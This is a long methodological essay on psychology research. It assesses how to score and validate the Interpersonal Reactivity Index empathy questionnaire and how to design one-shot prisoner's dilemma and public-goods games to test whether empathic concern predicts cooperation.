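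In a meta-analysis, Raimondi et al. (2023) combined 15 studies with 11,381 participants (their abstract gives 11 studies and 9,470). They report that Davis's original model fitted poorly in 12 of the 13 studies that had tested it. In the combined data, however, the best-fitting model also had four factors, and differed from Davis's only in moving item 13, about staying calm when someone gets hurt, from personal distress to empathic concern.

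That change is small and not very convincing. An item's loading shows how strongly the item reflects a factor, and item 13 loaded only .21 on empathic concern and .04 on personal distress, so it barely reflects either. In Gaggero and colleagues' study, its loading on personal distress was .22 in one French translation and above .50 in the other two, which suggests that the wording matters a lot.

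The meta-analysis may also make the four groups look more distinct than they are, because of how it estimated correlations between items. Few studies publish all of these correlations, so Raimondi's team reconstructed them from published loadings, and entered zero for any loading or correlation between factors that a study did not report.

The original four-factor model often fits badly, perhaps because strict tests let each item relate to only one factor, while real items overlap somewhat. Grevenstein (2020), in *Factorial validity and measurement invariance across gender groups of the German version*, found that the model fit better when each item could also relate to the other three factors. For example, people who get absorbed in films may also tend to agree with an item about being touched by events.

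I think this evidence supports using the four subscales as Davis proposed, while checking for weak items. It gives much less support to the other ways researchers combine the subscales.

### Two halves, or one total?

A popular alternative is to add the perspective taking and fantasy scores to get "cognitive empathy", and the empathic concern and personal distress scores to get "affective empathy". *"Mind 4 Partner Abuse" Task* (2025), for example, describes the IRI this way. Wang and colleagues found that this two-factor model fitted very badly, with a CFI of .56.

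In Davis's own data, empathic concern and personal distress were barely correlated (0.11 among men and 0.01 among women). If a researcher adds the two scores, a warm person who stays calm in a crisis can get the same "affective empathy" score as a cold person who panics. Under Batson's hypothesis, these two people have opposite motives, so the combined score can't be used to test it.

Adding only the empathic concern and perspective taking scores is easier to defend. The two scores correlated at about 0.3 in Davis's data, and Wang and colleagues found that a model of the two with a shared general factor had a CFI of 0.96. They estimated that the general factor accounted for 51% of the variation in the combined score (confidence interval 41% to 60%), just above the 50% they required.

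Wang and colleagues also recommend against using the empathic concern subscale alone, on the grounds that it adds little information beyond the general factor. Following this advice would rule out the most direct test of Batson's hypothesis. But the three items with the highest loadings on the general factor all come from the empathic concern subscale. The factor may therefore largely reflect empathic concern, in which case the subscale is a good measure of something important. They also estimated that 42% of the reliable variation in empathic concern was separate from the general factor, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16% to 68%.

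Researchers who use a total of all four subscales often point to its high alpha. This is weak evidence, because alpha rises with the number of items even if they measure several things. If the four subscales were unrelated, and each had seven items and an alpha of .75, the alpha of the 28-item total would still be .67. So the alpha of .80 that *"Mind 4 Partner Abuse" Task* reports for the whole IRI doesn't show that the IRI measures one trait.

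### Do fantasy and personal distress belong?

Whether these two subscales measure empathy depends partly on the definition. Davis later defined empathy as a set of responses to another person's experiences, and getting upset at someone's suffering is one such response. People who define empathy as understanding others or caring about them have good reason to leave out personal distress.

The correlations support leaving out personal distress. In Davis's data, people who scored higher on perspective taking scored lower on personal distress (−0.16 among men and −0.29 among women). In Gaggero and colleagues' study, personal distress correlated at 0.46 to 0.52 with a general anxiety questionnaire and at about 0.3 with a depression questionnaire, while empathic concern was related to neither. Several distress items are about emergencies or tense situations and don't mention anyone suffering, so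 an anxious person could agree with them without reacting unusually to other people's troubles.

Whether to include the fantasy subscale is harder to decide. It correlated at about 0.3 with empathic concern in Davis's data, and someone who feels for a character in a novel might well feel for a stranger. But item 1 covers daydreams about things that might happen to oneself, which have no obvious connection with other people, and it loaded at only .38 to .42 in the French translations. Some researchers now omit the subscale. *Self-Compassion Facets as Mediators of the Relationship Between Self-Esteem and Well-Being* (2025) used a 16-item short form of the IRI and dropped the four fantasy items because of doubts about what they measure.

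### Short forms and translations

Short forms save time, which matters when participants also have to learn the rules of a game. They also tend to fit the four-factor model well. *Metric Goodness and Measurement Invariance of the Italian Brief Version of Interpersonal Reactivity Index* (2021) reports a CFI of .975 for 16 items in a sample of 300. But its authors chose those items for their high loadings, so the good fit is unsurprising.

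Shortening a subscale lowers its reliability. If seven items have an alpha of .70, four items of the same quality have an alpha of about .57. A Belgian team found that a 15-item French version fitted Davis's model well but had alphas below .70 for empathic concern and perspective taking. Shortening can also remove reversed items. A 16-item German version, with four items for each subscale, has none of the original nine, so someone who agrees with everything will appear extremely empathic. Since the full empathic concern subscale has only seven items, I see little reason to shorten it. A researcher who is short of time can leave out whole subscales instead, which Konrath considers appropriate.

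When a study uses translated questionnaires to compare countries, a difference in average scores is meaningful only if people with the same level of empathy give the same answers in both languages. This is called scalar invariance. Weaker forms require only that the items group in the same way (configural invariance) or that they also have the same loadings (metric invariance).

*How does dispositional mindfulness foster prosocial behavior?* (2024) tested all three forms of invariance with Chinese and Indonesian participants. It concluded that the IRI had the two weaker forms but not scalar invariance, and advised caution in comparing averages. Even this conclusion seems too generous, since the CFI for the weakest form was .67, far below the usual minimum. Among the Indonesians, the alpha for the fantasy subscale was .43. Given these figures, I wouldn't trust a comparison of the two countries'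 correlations either.

The choice of translation may matter less within one language. The three French versions had similar alphas and similar correlations with other questionnaires, although six professional translators found faults in the wording of each. Gaggero and colleagues slightly prefer the Canadian and Belgian versions to the Swiss one.

### Which subscale for which hypothesis

Someone testing whether concern for others leads to cooperation should use the empathic concern subscale, although its items don't fit social dilemmas perfectly. Konrath notes that the items are about people in need, and the other player usually isn't in need. Some psychologists distinguish sympathy, a response to someone's present trouble, from tenderness, a fondness for the vulnerable, such as children and small animals, and the subscale has items of both kinds. Tenderness seems especially unlikely to affect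 how someone treats an anonymous adult in a laboratory, so a weak correlation between the subscale and cooperation would not show that concern has no effect.

The perspective-taking scale suits a hypothesis about expectations, but it too is an imperfect match. Some of its items are about friends or people the respondent is upset with, and none is about a stranger the respondent will never meet.

Personal distress and fantasy are useful mainly for comparison. A table of payoffs shows no one suffering and has no character to identify with, so neither subscale should predict cooperation very well. If fantasy predicted cooperation as strongly as empathic concern did, I would suspect something else was responsible, such as a tendency to describe oneself as emotional. Fantasy could matter more in experiments where participants first read a story about the other player.

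A researcher with a broader hypothesis, that people who are generally attentive to others cooperate more, can reasonably add the empathic concern and perspective taking scores together. They should still report the two subscales separately, and should decide before seeing the data which score will test the hypothesis. Otherwise they can try several scores and report whichever one happens to correlate with cooperation.

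### Scoring mistakes that spoil a test

The most common mistake is to sum all four subscales. Suppose Ana scores 26 on empathic concern, 22 on perspective taking, 16 on fantasy and 4 on personal distress, while Ben scores 16, 12, 18 and 22. Both total 68, although Ana is much more concerned about others and Ben is much more easily upset. *Factors associated with empathy among medical students* (2026) reports such a total alongside the subscales, and on that total a student who loses control in emergencies scores as more empathic than an otherwise similar student who doesn't.

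Von Bieberstein, Essl and Friedrich (2021), in *Empathy*, a study of economic games, similarly averaged all 16 items of the German short form and assigned each of 109 students to one of five levels of empathy, from very low to very high. They mainly wanted to know whether people expect more generosity from someone described as more empathic, and give that person more money. They found that people did both. A single label is convenient for that purpose, but it would be a bad way to test whether empathic people are themselves more generous, since a quarter of the items measure personal distress.

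Even if the other subscales have no separate relationship with cooperation, including them makes the total score a weaker predictor than empathic concern alone. Suppose empathic concern correlates at 0.20 with cooperation, and the other three subscales are related to cooperation only because they overlap with concern. Empathic concern correlated at 0.68 with the total in Wang and colleagues' data, so the total would correlate with cooperation at only about 0.14. A study would need roughly twice as many participants to detect that correlation.

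Splitting the sample at the median into "high" and "low" empathy groups also discards information. If the median is 20.5, people who score 20 and 21 go into different groups, while those who score 21 and 28 go into the same one. When scores follow a bell curve, the split reduces a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.16, and the study needs over 50% more participants to keep the same statistical power. Summing the subscales and then splitting the total leaves a correlation of about 0.11.

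The median also varies between samples, so the same person could count as highly empathic in one study and unempathic in another. In a sample of both sexes, more women than men will usually fall in the "high" group, because women tend to score higher. Konrath points out that the IRI has no cut-off scores and that Davis designed it as a continuous measure.

Sorting people into types repeats the same fault for each subscale. Davis wrote that the subscales allow many "empathy constellations", which may have encouraged the practice. Splitting each of the four subscales into high and low gives 16 types. *Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma* sorted people into types and had 47 participants, so 16 types would average about three people each. If two of the three people in a type cooperate, the cooperation rate is 67%, and one person choosing differently would change it to 33% or 100%.

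## Checking that the score reflects empathy

Maya, who scored 20 out of 28 on empathic concern, may feel for people in trouble about as often as the average person. Or she may seldom feel for them but want to see herself as warm, or want the researcher to see her that way. Alpha and retest correlations can't distinguish these possibilities, because someone who exaggerates may do so on every item, and again two months later. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what the researcher thinks it measures, and checking it requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

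### Self-ratings against performance

One check is to compare how people describe themselves with how well they read others. In a typical performance test, people look at faces or watch videos and judge what someone is feeling. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Questionnaire scores for cognitive empathy, the understanding of what others think and feel, explained only about 1% of the variation in test performance, a correlation of about 0.1. An earlier meta-analysis (Hall and colleagues, 2009) found a correlation of 0.12. At that level, about 54% of the people who rate themselves above the median also perform above it, compared with 50% by chance.

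Scores for affective empathy, which covers sharing others' feelings and caring about them, did not predict performance at reading people significantly better or worse than perspective-taking scores did. This weakens the case for treating a perspective-taking score as a measure of that skill.

This low average could hide stronger links for particular scales or tests, since results in the two meta-analyses ranged from −0.24 to 0.48. In *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022) looked for such links in data from 2,376 people. They separated the IRI's perspective-taking scale from measures of the tendency to catch pleasant or unpleasant emotions. They also separated simple tests, such as recognising emotion in body movements, from harder ones. They found little evidence of a link in any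 comparison. How easily people recognised their own emotions predicted their performance better. The study did not include empathic concern.

Newer results are similar. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between self-reported cognitive empathy and accuracy in naming emotions from natural facial expressions. Accuracy correlated more strongly with general cognitive ability (0.37), so a high score on the test may reflect intelligence more than empathy.

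Questionnaire and test scores can agree better for affective empathy than for cognitive empathy. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) compared the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy with the Multifaceted Empathy Test, which uses photographs of people, and found correlations of −0.06 for cognitive empathy and 0.31 for affective empathy. But in the affective part of the test, participants report how much they feel for the person in the photograph, so the 0.31 is largely a correlation between two self-reports.

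### What the performance tests measure

Empathic-accuracy tasks come closest to having a correct answer. A speaker describes a happy or painful event on video and rates how they felt from moment to moment. Participants watch the video and rate how they think the speaker felt, and their score depends on how closely the two sets of ratings match. If participants rate their own feelings instead, the comparison measures how much they share the speaker's feelings.

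These tasks take time, and researchers have to account for some speakers showing their feelings more openly than others. Reading someone's feelings accurately is also different from being kind to them. Sunahara and colleagues cite evidence that partners who read each other less accurately during a conflict are more satisfied with their relationship.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test is cheaper and much more common. More than 1,500 studies have used it. It shows 36 photographs of people's eyes, each with four words for mental states, and the participant picks the word that fits best. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test's creators decided which answers were correct. They took the photographs from magazines and chose the words themselves. They kept an item if at least half of 225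 people picked the intended word and no more than a quarter picked any one wrong word.

The correct answer is therefore the most popular one in Britain, which may not be the most popular elsewhere. In a Chinese study, more than 60% of participants picked the same "wrong" word for one item, and the researchers counted it as correct.

Adding up the 36 answers makes sense only if they reflect a single ability. Higgins and colleagues tested this in nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people, and the single-ability model fitted badly in all nine. A model that separated positive, negative and neutral expressions also fitted badly in all of them.

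*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) reports that Eyes Test scores also depend strongly on vocabulary and that 58% of published alphas for the test are below .70. The study still used the test, partly because an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.49 between it and a test of understanding the characters in a short story. That correlation suggests the Eyes Test measures something useful, although people with large vocabularies might do well on both tests.

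Researchers still disagree about how serious these faults are. Murphy and Hall defended the test in 2024, arguing that its critics had mistaken poor reporting for poor validity and given too little weight to its relationships with other measures. The critics replied in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024) that most findings from the test lack support and can't be interpreted. They also argued their case for a wider audience in The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*. Whoever is right, a test with these problems is a poor standard for judging a questionnaire.

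### Caring and being able

Defenders of questionnaires can also object that performance tests measure ability, while the IRI measures self-reported tendencies. People taking a performance test are told to try, so their scores reveal little about who would try unprompted. A person may read faces well without caring what they reveal, or care a great deal and read them badly. *Measures of empathy and compassion* (2024), a review, suggests that the 1% figure could mean either that people are bad judges of their own empathy or that the questionnaires and tests measure different things.

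Some evidence suggests that motivation matters. *Gender difference in self-reported empathy* (Rajasekhar, Redly and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which paying people removed the gender difference in how accurately they judged others' emotions, and another in which payment made people more willing to take someone else's perspective. If money can do this, some people who seem unempathic in daily life may be able to understand others but seldom make the effort.

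The defence is strongest for empathic concern, because concern has no correct amount that a test could score answers against. It is also stronger for anonymous one-shot games than for most social situations. Players in these games cannot see each other's faces, so skill at reading faces can hardly affect their choices. A near-zero correlation with the Eyes Test is therefore a weak reason to reject the IRI for research on these games.

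However, a low correlation with ability doesn't show that the IRI measures motivation. Studies would also have to show that people with high scores feel more when someone needs their concern, or do more to help. The evidence for this is positive but limited. *Alexithymia and sensory processing sensitivity account for unique variance in the prediction* (2023) found that people with higher other-oriented scores, based partly on the IRI, reported somewhat stronger emotions while watching films. But people could exaggerate those reports too.

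Sunahara and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Jordan and colleagues that compared several kinds of empathy as predictors of helpful behaviour. After accounting for the overlap between them, the study found that concern and perspective taking were associated with more helpful behaviour, while catching others' emotions was either unrelated to it or associated with less. We would expect this if the first two scales measured a motive to help and the third mostly measured sensitivity.

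### Acquaintances and brain scans

Researchers can ask Maya's friends to fill in the questionnaire about her. Her friends have seen how she behaves over months or years, much longer than a laboratory test can observe her, and they have less reason than she does to exaggerate her kindness. But Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, point out that people who rate an acquaintance usually like that person and rate them too favourably. If Maya and her friend both describe her as very caring, both descriptions may be too favourable. Friends also mostly see how she treats people she knows, whereas a one-shot game is played with a stranger. Researchers must also recruit a second person for every participant.

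Bodily responses are harder to fake but also harder to interpret. Skin conductance, for example, rises with both empathic concern and personal distress, so it can't by itself distinguish them.

Changes in brain activity correlate only weakly with questionnaire scores. In *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* (2020), personal distress scores correlated at 0.23 to 0.27 with activity in the left anterior insula, a region that often responds to others' pain. Fantasy scores correlated at 0.21 with activity in another region. The study reports no such correlation for empathic concern.

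Brain measures of empathy may not agree with one another. *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (2023) measured the same people's empathy for pain in one task and their emotional reactions to violence in another. Their ratings correlated at 0.23 to 0.28 across the tasks, but their brain responses in the two tasks were almost unrelated. Scanning people during only one task would therefore reveal little about their general tendency to empathise, and it costs far more than a questionnaire.

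### The wish to seem kind

Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure socially desirable responding, the tendency to give flattering answers. The items describe admirable habits that hardly anyone keeps up all the time, such as never gossiping, so psychologists treat strong agreement as a sign of exaggeration. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding separates impression management, which is deliberate, from self-deceptive enhancement, in which people believe their own flattering answers. A short form has eight items for each, with alphas of .63 to .82 for self-deception and .66 to .73 for impression management, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the professional forensic stigma scale* (2026).

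In *Let Me Show You How Nice I Am* (2020), Sassenrath found that both tendencies were related to IRI scores. People in an experiment from the same paper reported less empathy for a person in need when they had less opportunity to make a good impression.

In a sample of 155 people, Rajasekhar and colleagues found that desirability scores correlated with empathic concern at 0.32 among women and 0.35 among men, so the two share 10% to 12% of their variation. The correlation with perspective taking was 0.58 among women and 0.28 among men. Some of this correlation may arise because the two scales ask similar questions, since one desirability item is about always accepting other people's opinions.

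In the same study, half of the participants read that the IRI measured empathy and the other half read that it measured social abilities. The first group scored higher on empathic concern, by the equivalent of 1.7 points for women and 2.3 for men on Davis's 28-point scale. The other three subscales did not differ significantly between the groups. A few words in the instructions can therefore shift empathic concern scores by about as much as the gap between women and men in Davis's data.

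Exaggeration could inflate a correlation between concern and cooperation or hide one. If participants think the experimenter will see their choices, those who want to seem kind may claim to be caring and also cooperate, and the two measures will correlate even if concern has no effect. If choices are private and cooperating costs money, the same people may claim to be caring and then defect, which weakens any real correlation. For example, suppose the correlation would be 0.20 with honest answers. If exaggeration unrelated to behaviour accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, the correlation would fall to about 0.17.

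Many researchers try to correct for socially desirable responding by measuring it and removing its influence statistically. But a high desirability score is ambiguous, because a person who claims never to gossip may be exaggerating or may be unusually virtuous.

Lanz and colleagues used economic games to test whether high scores on social desirability scales more often reflect exaggeration or virtue. They reasoned that high scorers should behave less generously than others if they are exaggerating, and more generously if they are virtuous. Across 41 samples with 8,980 people, the correlation between desirability scores and generosity was 0.04 overall, 0.07 in hypothetical games, and 0.02 when people played for money. They concluded that the scales don't clearly measure either exaggeration or virtue, and that researchers should stop using them.

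Their result also limits how much desirability, as these scales measure it, could distort the correlation between empathic concern and cooperation. The correlation that a third variable can create between two others is the product of its correlations with each. Desirability correlates at 0.33 with empathic concern and 0.04 with behaviour in games, so it could create a correlation of only about 0.01. If concern correlated at 0.20 with cooperation, correcting for desirability would change almost nothing. But if the scales are poor measures of the wish to seem kind, these figures can't rule out a larger distortion.

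Changing the answer options has not solved the problem either. In a Brazilian undergraduate thesis, *Desejabilidade social e avaliação da empatia em testes de autorrelato*, Toniato (2025) found a correlation of 0.35 between desirability and scores on an ordinary empathy questionnaire. When people instead rated whether each of their behaviours should happen less or more often, the correlation disappeared. But these answers measure how satisfied people are with their own behaviour. A very caring person who thinks she already does enough would choose the middle option, as would an uncaring person who feels no need to change.

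### Empathy or a neighbouring trait

Even if people answer honestly, their scores may predict cooperation for reasons other than empathy, because empathic people tend to have other traits that could make them cooperate. The closest of these to empathy is agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) divides agreeableness into compassion (emotional concern about others) and politeness (respect for others and for social norms). The HEXACO model has a separate trait of honesty-humility, and it defines agreeableness mainly as patience and forgiveness.

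Toniato's ordinary empathy questionnaire correlated at 0.67 with agreeableness. Gaggero and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.55 to 0.57, between two scales meant to measure empathy, the IRI's concern scale and the Empathy Quotient. Unreliable measurement also makes the overlap between empathy and agreeableness look smaller than it is. If the two questionnaires each had a reliability of 0.80, the traits behind them would correlate at about 0.84, and it would be hard to say how they differed.

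The claim that empathy in particular predicts cooperation means that, among people alike in these other traits, the more empathic cooperate more. Whether a test of this claim is fair depends on which traits the researcher holds constant. Compassion is a bad choice because it is nearly the same as empathic concern. Among people with equal compassion, differences in concern scores come largely from item wording and measurement error. Concern could therefore affect cooperation even if those differences did not predict it.

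Politeness and honesty-humility are much better choices, because they offer rival explanations for cooperation. A polite person may cooperate because it seems proper, and a fair-minded person because exploiting a stranger seems wrong. Neither needs to feel anything for the other player. Zhao and colleagues found that politeness, but not compassion, was associated with more generous behaviour across their games. Suppose cooperation correlates at 0.15 with concern and at 0.25 with politeness, and the two traits correlate at 0.50. Among equally polite people, the correlation between concern and cooperation would be only 0.03.

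Low psychopathy raises both problems. Psychopathic traits include callousness, so a psychopathy questionnaire partly measures a lack of empathy. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* found that people with more affective empathy had fewer psychopathic traits, but warned that its questionnaires may contain overlapping items. Psychopathy also includes a willingness to manipulate people. In *The psychopath's dilemma*, Curry, Chesters and Viding (2011) found that the subscale for this, Machiavellian egocentricity, was especially linked with defection in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A total psychopathy score could therefore predict defection mainly because it identifies manipulative people, whether or not they lack concern for others.

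### Checks to build into a study

One small study can't establish whether the IRI is valid. With 100 participants, an observed correlation of 0.12 between the IRI and the Eyes Test would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.31, so we would learn very little from adding the Eyes Test. Other checks are more useful, and some take almost no extra work.

The researcher should leave the word "empathy" out of the advertisement, consent form and instructions, and tell participants only that the questionnaire is about how they see themselves. The game should pay real money, and the experimenter should not be able to link choices to names. Participants may cooperate to be consistent with having just described themselves as caring, or describe themselves as more caring because they have just cooperated. Giving the questionnaire several days before the game, as an apparently separate study,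 reduces both problems. If both must happen in one session, the researcher can randomise their order and check whether the correlation depends on it, although only a large sample would show this clearly.

If there is time for more questions, short scales of politeness and honesty-humility are more useful than a desirability scale. A researcher who includes a desirability scale should report its correlations with concern and cooperation, and also report the main result without correcting for desirability.

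Another useful check is whether empathic concern scores predict sympathy in the same sample. After the game, when it can no longer affect their choices, participants can read a short account of someone in trouble and rate how sympathetic they feel. People with higher scores should report more sympathy. If they clearly don't, the questionnaire probably did not measure empathic concern in this sample, and a zero correlation with cooperation would be poor evidence that empathy doesn't predict it.

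The researcher could instead let participants anonymously give some of their earnings to the person. That would test the questionnaire against behaviour that costs them money, but the amount given should not replace the empathy score. The amount would partly measure general generosity, so a correlation with cooperation might show only that generous people are generous in both tasks.

With a larger budget, the researcher can ask some participants to name a friend, who then answers the seven concern items about the participant. With 60 pairs, a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of ratings would have a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.51. This would show that friends and participants agree to some extent, but it would leave the strength of their agreement uncertain.

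## Designing the one-shot game

Most design mistakes weaken the correlation between empathy and cooperation, because they give people reasons to cooperate or defect that have nothing to do with the other player. A few can create a correlation by themselves. Many design mistakes leave traces in the data, but the researcher has to plan to look for them.

### Prisoner's dilemma, public-goods game or dictator game

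The prisoner's dilemma suits a test of empathic concern because each player's choice affects only one other person. In a public-goods game, a contribution helps several people a little, so the predicted effect of empathic concern depends on whether a player considers the others' total gain or their average gain. The public-goods game is better for a researcher interested in groups, since it resembles paying taxes or doing housework in a shared flat.

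Players may also pay more attention to the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game. Charness and colleagues found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma rose from 23% to 60% as the reward for mutual cooperation increased. Struwe and colleagues raised the return on contributions to a one-time public good and found no increase in cooperation. These studies had different participants, but if players ignore how much good their contribution does, concern for others can't have much influence on what they give. A cluster of contributions at half the endowment is one warning sign that players are ignoring the return.

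A dictator game is simpler than either, but it measures something different. One player divides a sum of money and the other takes what she is given. She can't affect the divider's earnings, so the divider doesn't need to trust her or fear exploitation. The total is also fixed, so giving £1 costs £1, and a player who cared only about the two payoffs would need a λ of at least 1 to give anything. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would cooperate in the pound game, where the threshold is 0.25, and keep everything in the dictator game. Thielmann and colleagues point out that giving in a dictator game can make the two payoffs more equal, while cooperating in a social dilemma can increase their sum. A correlation between empathy and dictator giving is therefore evidence about generosity or fairness, and a researcher shouldn't report it as evidence about cooperation.

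### Yes-or-no or graded choices

A yes-or-no choice shows only whether a player's inclination to cooperate is above or below a threshold. If that inclination follows a bell curve across players and correlates at 0.20 with empathic concern, the correlation between concern and the choice itself is about 0.16 when half of players cooperate and about 0.12 when 90% do.

A graded choice can keep more of this information. In a graded pound game, each player starts with £2 and can send the other up to £1 in steps of 10p, and the other receives four times the amount sent. When each player sends either £1 or nothing, the payoffs are the same as in the original game. If both send £1, each ends with £5. If neither sends anything, each keeps £2. If only one sends £1, that player ends with £1 and the other with £6.

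The drawback of the graded version is that 50p is an easy answer for someone who is unsure about the game. If 50p is much more common among people who got the control questions wrong, it probably reflects confusion more than moderate concern. If almost everyone sends nothing or £1, as the simple model predicts, the graded version adds nothing but does little harm.

### Setting the payoffs with the K index

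The K index, which Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah introduced in 1965, measures how far the players' interests agree:

K = (R − P)/(T − S).

K is what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting, divided by the gap between a lone defector's payoff and a lone cooperator's. In a prisoner's dilemma, K lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means strong conflict.

In a game with T = £10, R = £6, P = £4 and S = £0, each player earns £2 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and a lone defector earns £10 more than a lone cooperator, so K = 2/10 = 0.2. If R is £9 and P is £1 instead, each player earns £8 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. The difference between a lone defector and a lone cooperator is still £10, so K = 0.8.

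Hashidate's general rule implies that a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate when λ is at least (1 − K)/(1 + K).

| Game | T, R, P, S | K | λ needed if the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conflict | 10, 6, 4, 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Public-goods game (four players, return of 0.4) | 44, 32, 20, 8 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
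| High-temptation game | 800, 500, 200, 90 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Prison game | 0, −6, −72, −120 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Pound game | 6, 5, 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Weak conflict | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the public-goods game, R is your payoff when everyone contributes everything, P when nobody contributes, T when only you keep your money, and S when only you contribute.

The average K in the studies that Thielmann and colleagues collected was 0.4. This corresponds to a λ of 0.43, which is a lot of weight for a player to give the payoff of someone they will never meet. They expected traits such as empathy to matter more when K is low, because defecting is then more tempting, but a very low K may leave hardly any cooperators to study.

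Researchers should report all four payoffs because K does not fully describe a game. The prison game and the pound game have similar K values, but expectations matter a great deal in the first and not at all in the second.

Badly chosen payoffs lead nearly everyone to make the same choice. A pilot with 40 people estimates the cooperation rate to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to spot this problem before the main study.

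### Real or hypothetical money

Thielmann and colleagues compared games played for real money with hypothetical games for 28 traits, and found that most traits had almost the same correlation with prosocial behaviour in both. Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were exceptions, with stronger negative correlations in hypothetical games. The correlation for altruism, which is closely related to empathy, did not differ significantly.

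It is less clear whether paying participants changes how much they cooperate. Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior: A Multilevel Meta-Analysis*, combined data on nearly 2,500 people from 15 studies and found no evidence that payment changed how prosocially people behaved. But those studies differed in many other ways, and in the one direct test that Kline and colleagues knew of, people were less generous in a prisoner's dilemma when the money was real.

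Real money is better than hypothetical payoffs because the hypothesis is that empathic people will give something up. The stakes can be small. A researcher who can't afford to pay everyone can pay a random subset and check whether the unpaid participants cooperate more.

### Who can see the choice, and who receives the money

Keeping players anonymous to each other removes concerns about reputation and revenge, but revealing identities doesn't always increase cooperation. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* reports a field experiment in Namibia that used a single-round public-goods game. Some participants sat with their group, while others were told they would never learn who their partners were. Individual contributions stayed secret in both conditions, yet people who knew their partners' identities cooperated less. Researchers who let participants recognise each other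 therefore can't assume they know which way this biases the results.

To hide participants' identities from the experimenter, the study needs to use code numbers instead of names and have someone else hand out the payments. Participants also have to believe that their choices are anonymous. A quick question after the game can check whether they think the researchers could find out what they chose. If those who answer yes cooperated more, some of the cooperation may have been an attempt to look good to the researchers.

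The partner should be a real person. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found that 30% of participants shared money with a human, but only 9% shared with a machine when nobody received the money. When a person received the machine's money, about 24% shared. Participants who suspect that the partner is fictitious may therefore defect no matter how empathic they are.

About a third of the studies in Thielmann and colleagues' meta-analysis deceived participants in some way. Deception made a significant difference to how well a trait predicted behaviour for three of the 36 traits they could test, when chance alone would produce about two. One of the three was altruism, which predicted behaviour less well in studies with deception. This is weak evidence of harm, but avoiding deception takes little effort. The researcher can collect everyone's choices and pair people afterwards, so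 the players don't have to be present at the same time.

### Neutral wording

The wording of a game can determine whether a trait predicts cooperation. In *Cooperation, Framing and Political Attitudes*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) gave a large random sample of Danes one of two versions of a public-goods game with the same payoffs. Political attitudes made no difference to how much people contributed when they gave to the common account. Left-wingers cooperated significantly more when people could take from it, a difference that a study using only the first version would have missed.

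This may be partly because wording changes how well people understand the game. *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, by the same three economists, found that the give and take versions produced different levels of misunderstanding. After excluding people who misunderstood, the economists no longer found a significant effect of wording on cooperation, although a smaller sample also makes any effect harder to detect.

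The instructions should say "send" and "the other participant", and avoid words such as "help", "partner", "opponent" or "donate". If all participants read the same instructions, researchers can detect a mistake in the wording only by repeating the study with different instructions.

### Checking that people understand the game

Control questions usually describe some choices and ask what each player would earn. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, gave 616 participants at a Swiss university unlimited time and two attempts at each question, then showed them the correct answer. This is standard practice, but it lets participants pass by just copying the answer.

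Their participants then played one round with three computer players that contributed at random. Participants knew that no other person's earnings were at stake, so they had neither a selfish nor a kind reason to contribute. Yet 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of their money. In the later game with real people, contributions started at about 47%. At the end, only 25% correctly answered that the way to maximise earnings in a single round doesn't depend on what others contribute. Of those who did not answer correctly, 86% had contributed in the round with computers, compared with 69% of those who answered correctly.

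*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) found much the same among 845 people who stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their group. On average, they gave 34% of their money when the group was human and 30% when it was computerised. Only 7% matched the contributions of humans and gave computers nothing, as someone who understood the game and wanted to be fair should do.

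Other researchers think this overstates the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training and found that they contributed more when playing with humans than with computers. Participants had to answer ten control questions correctly before continuing, and at most 4% then failed a question about how to maximise their own earnings.

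Two replies criticised this conclusion. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74% of participants in one of the two experiments still answered incorrectly when asked whether the best contribution depends on what others do. The 4% had failed an easier question, which stated what the others had contributed and asked for the most profitable response. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that the experiments can't show that training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with less training.

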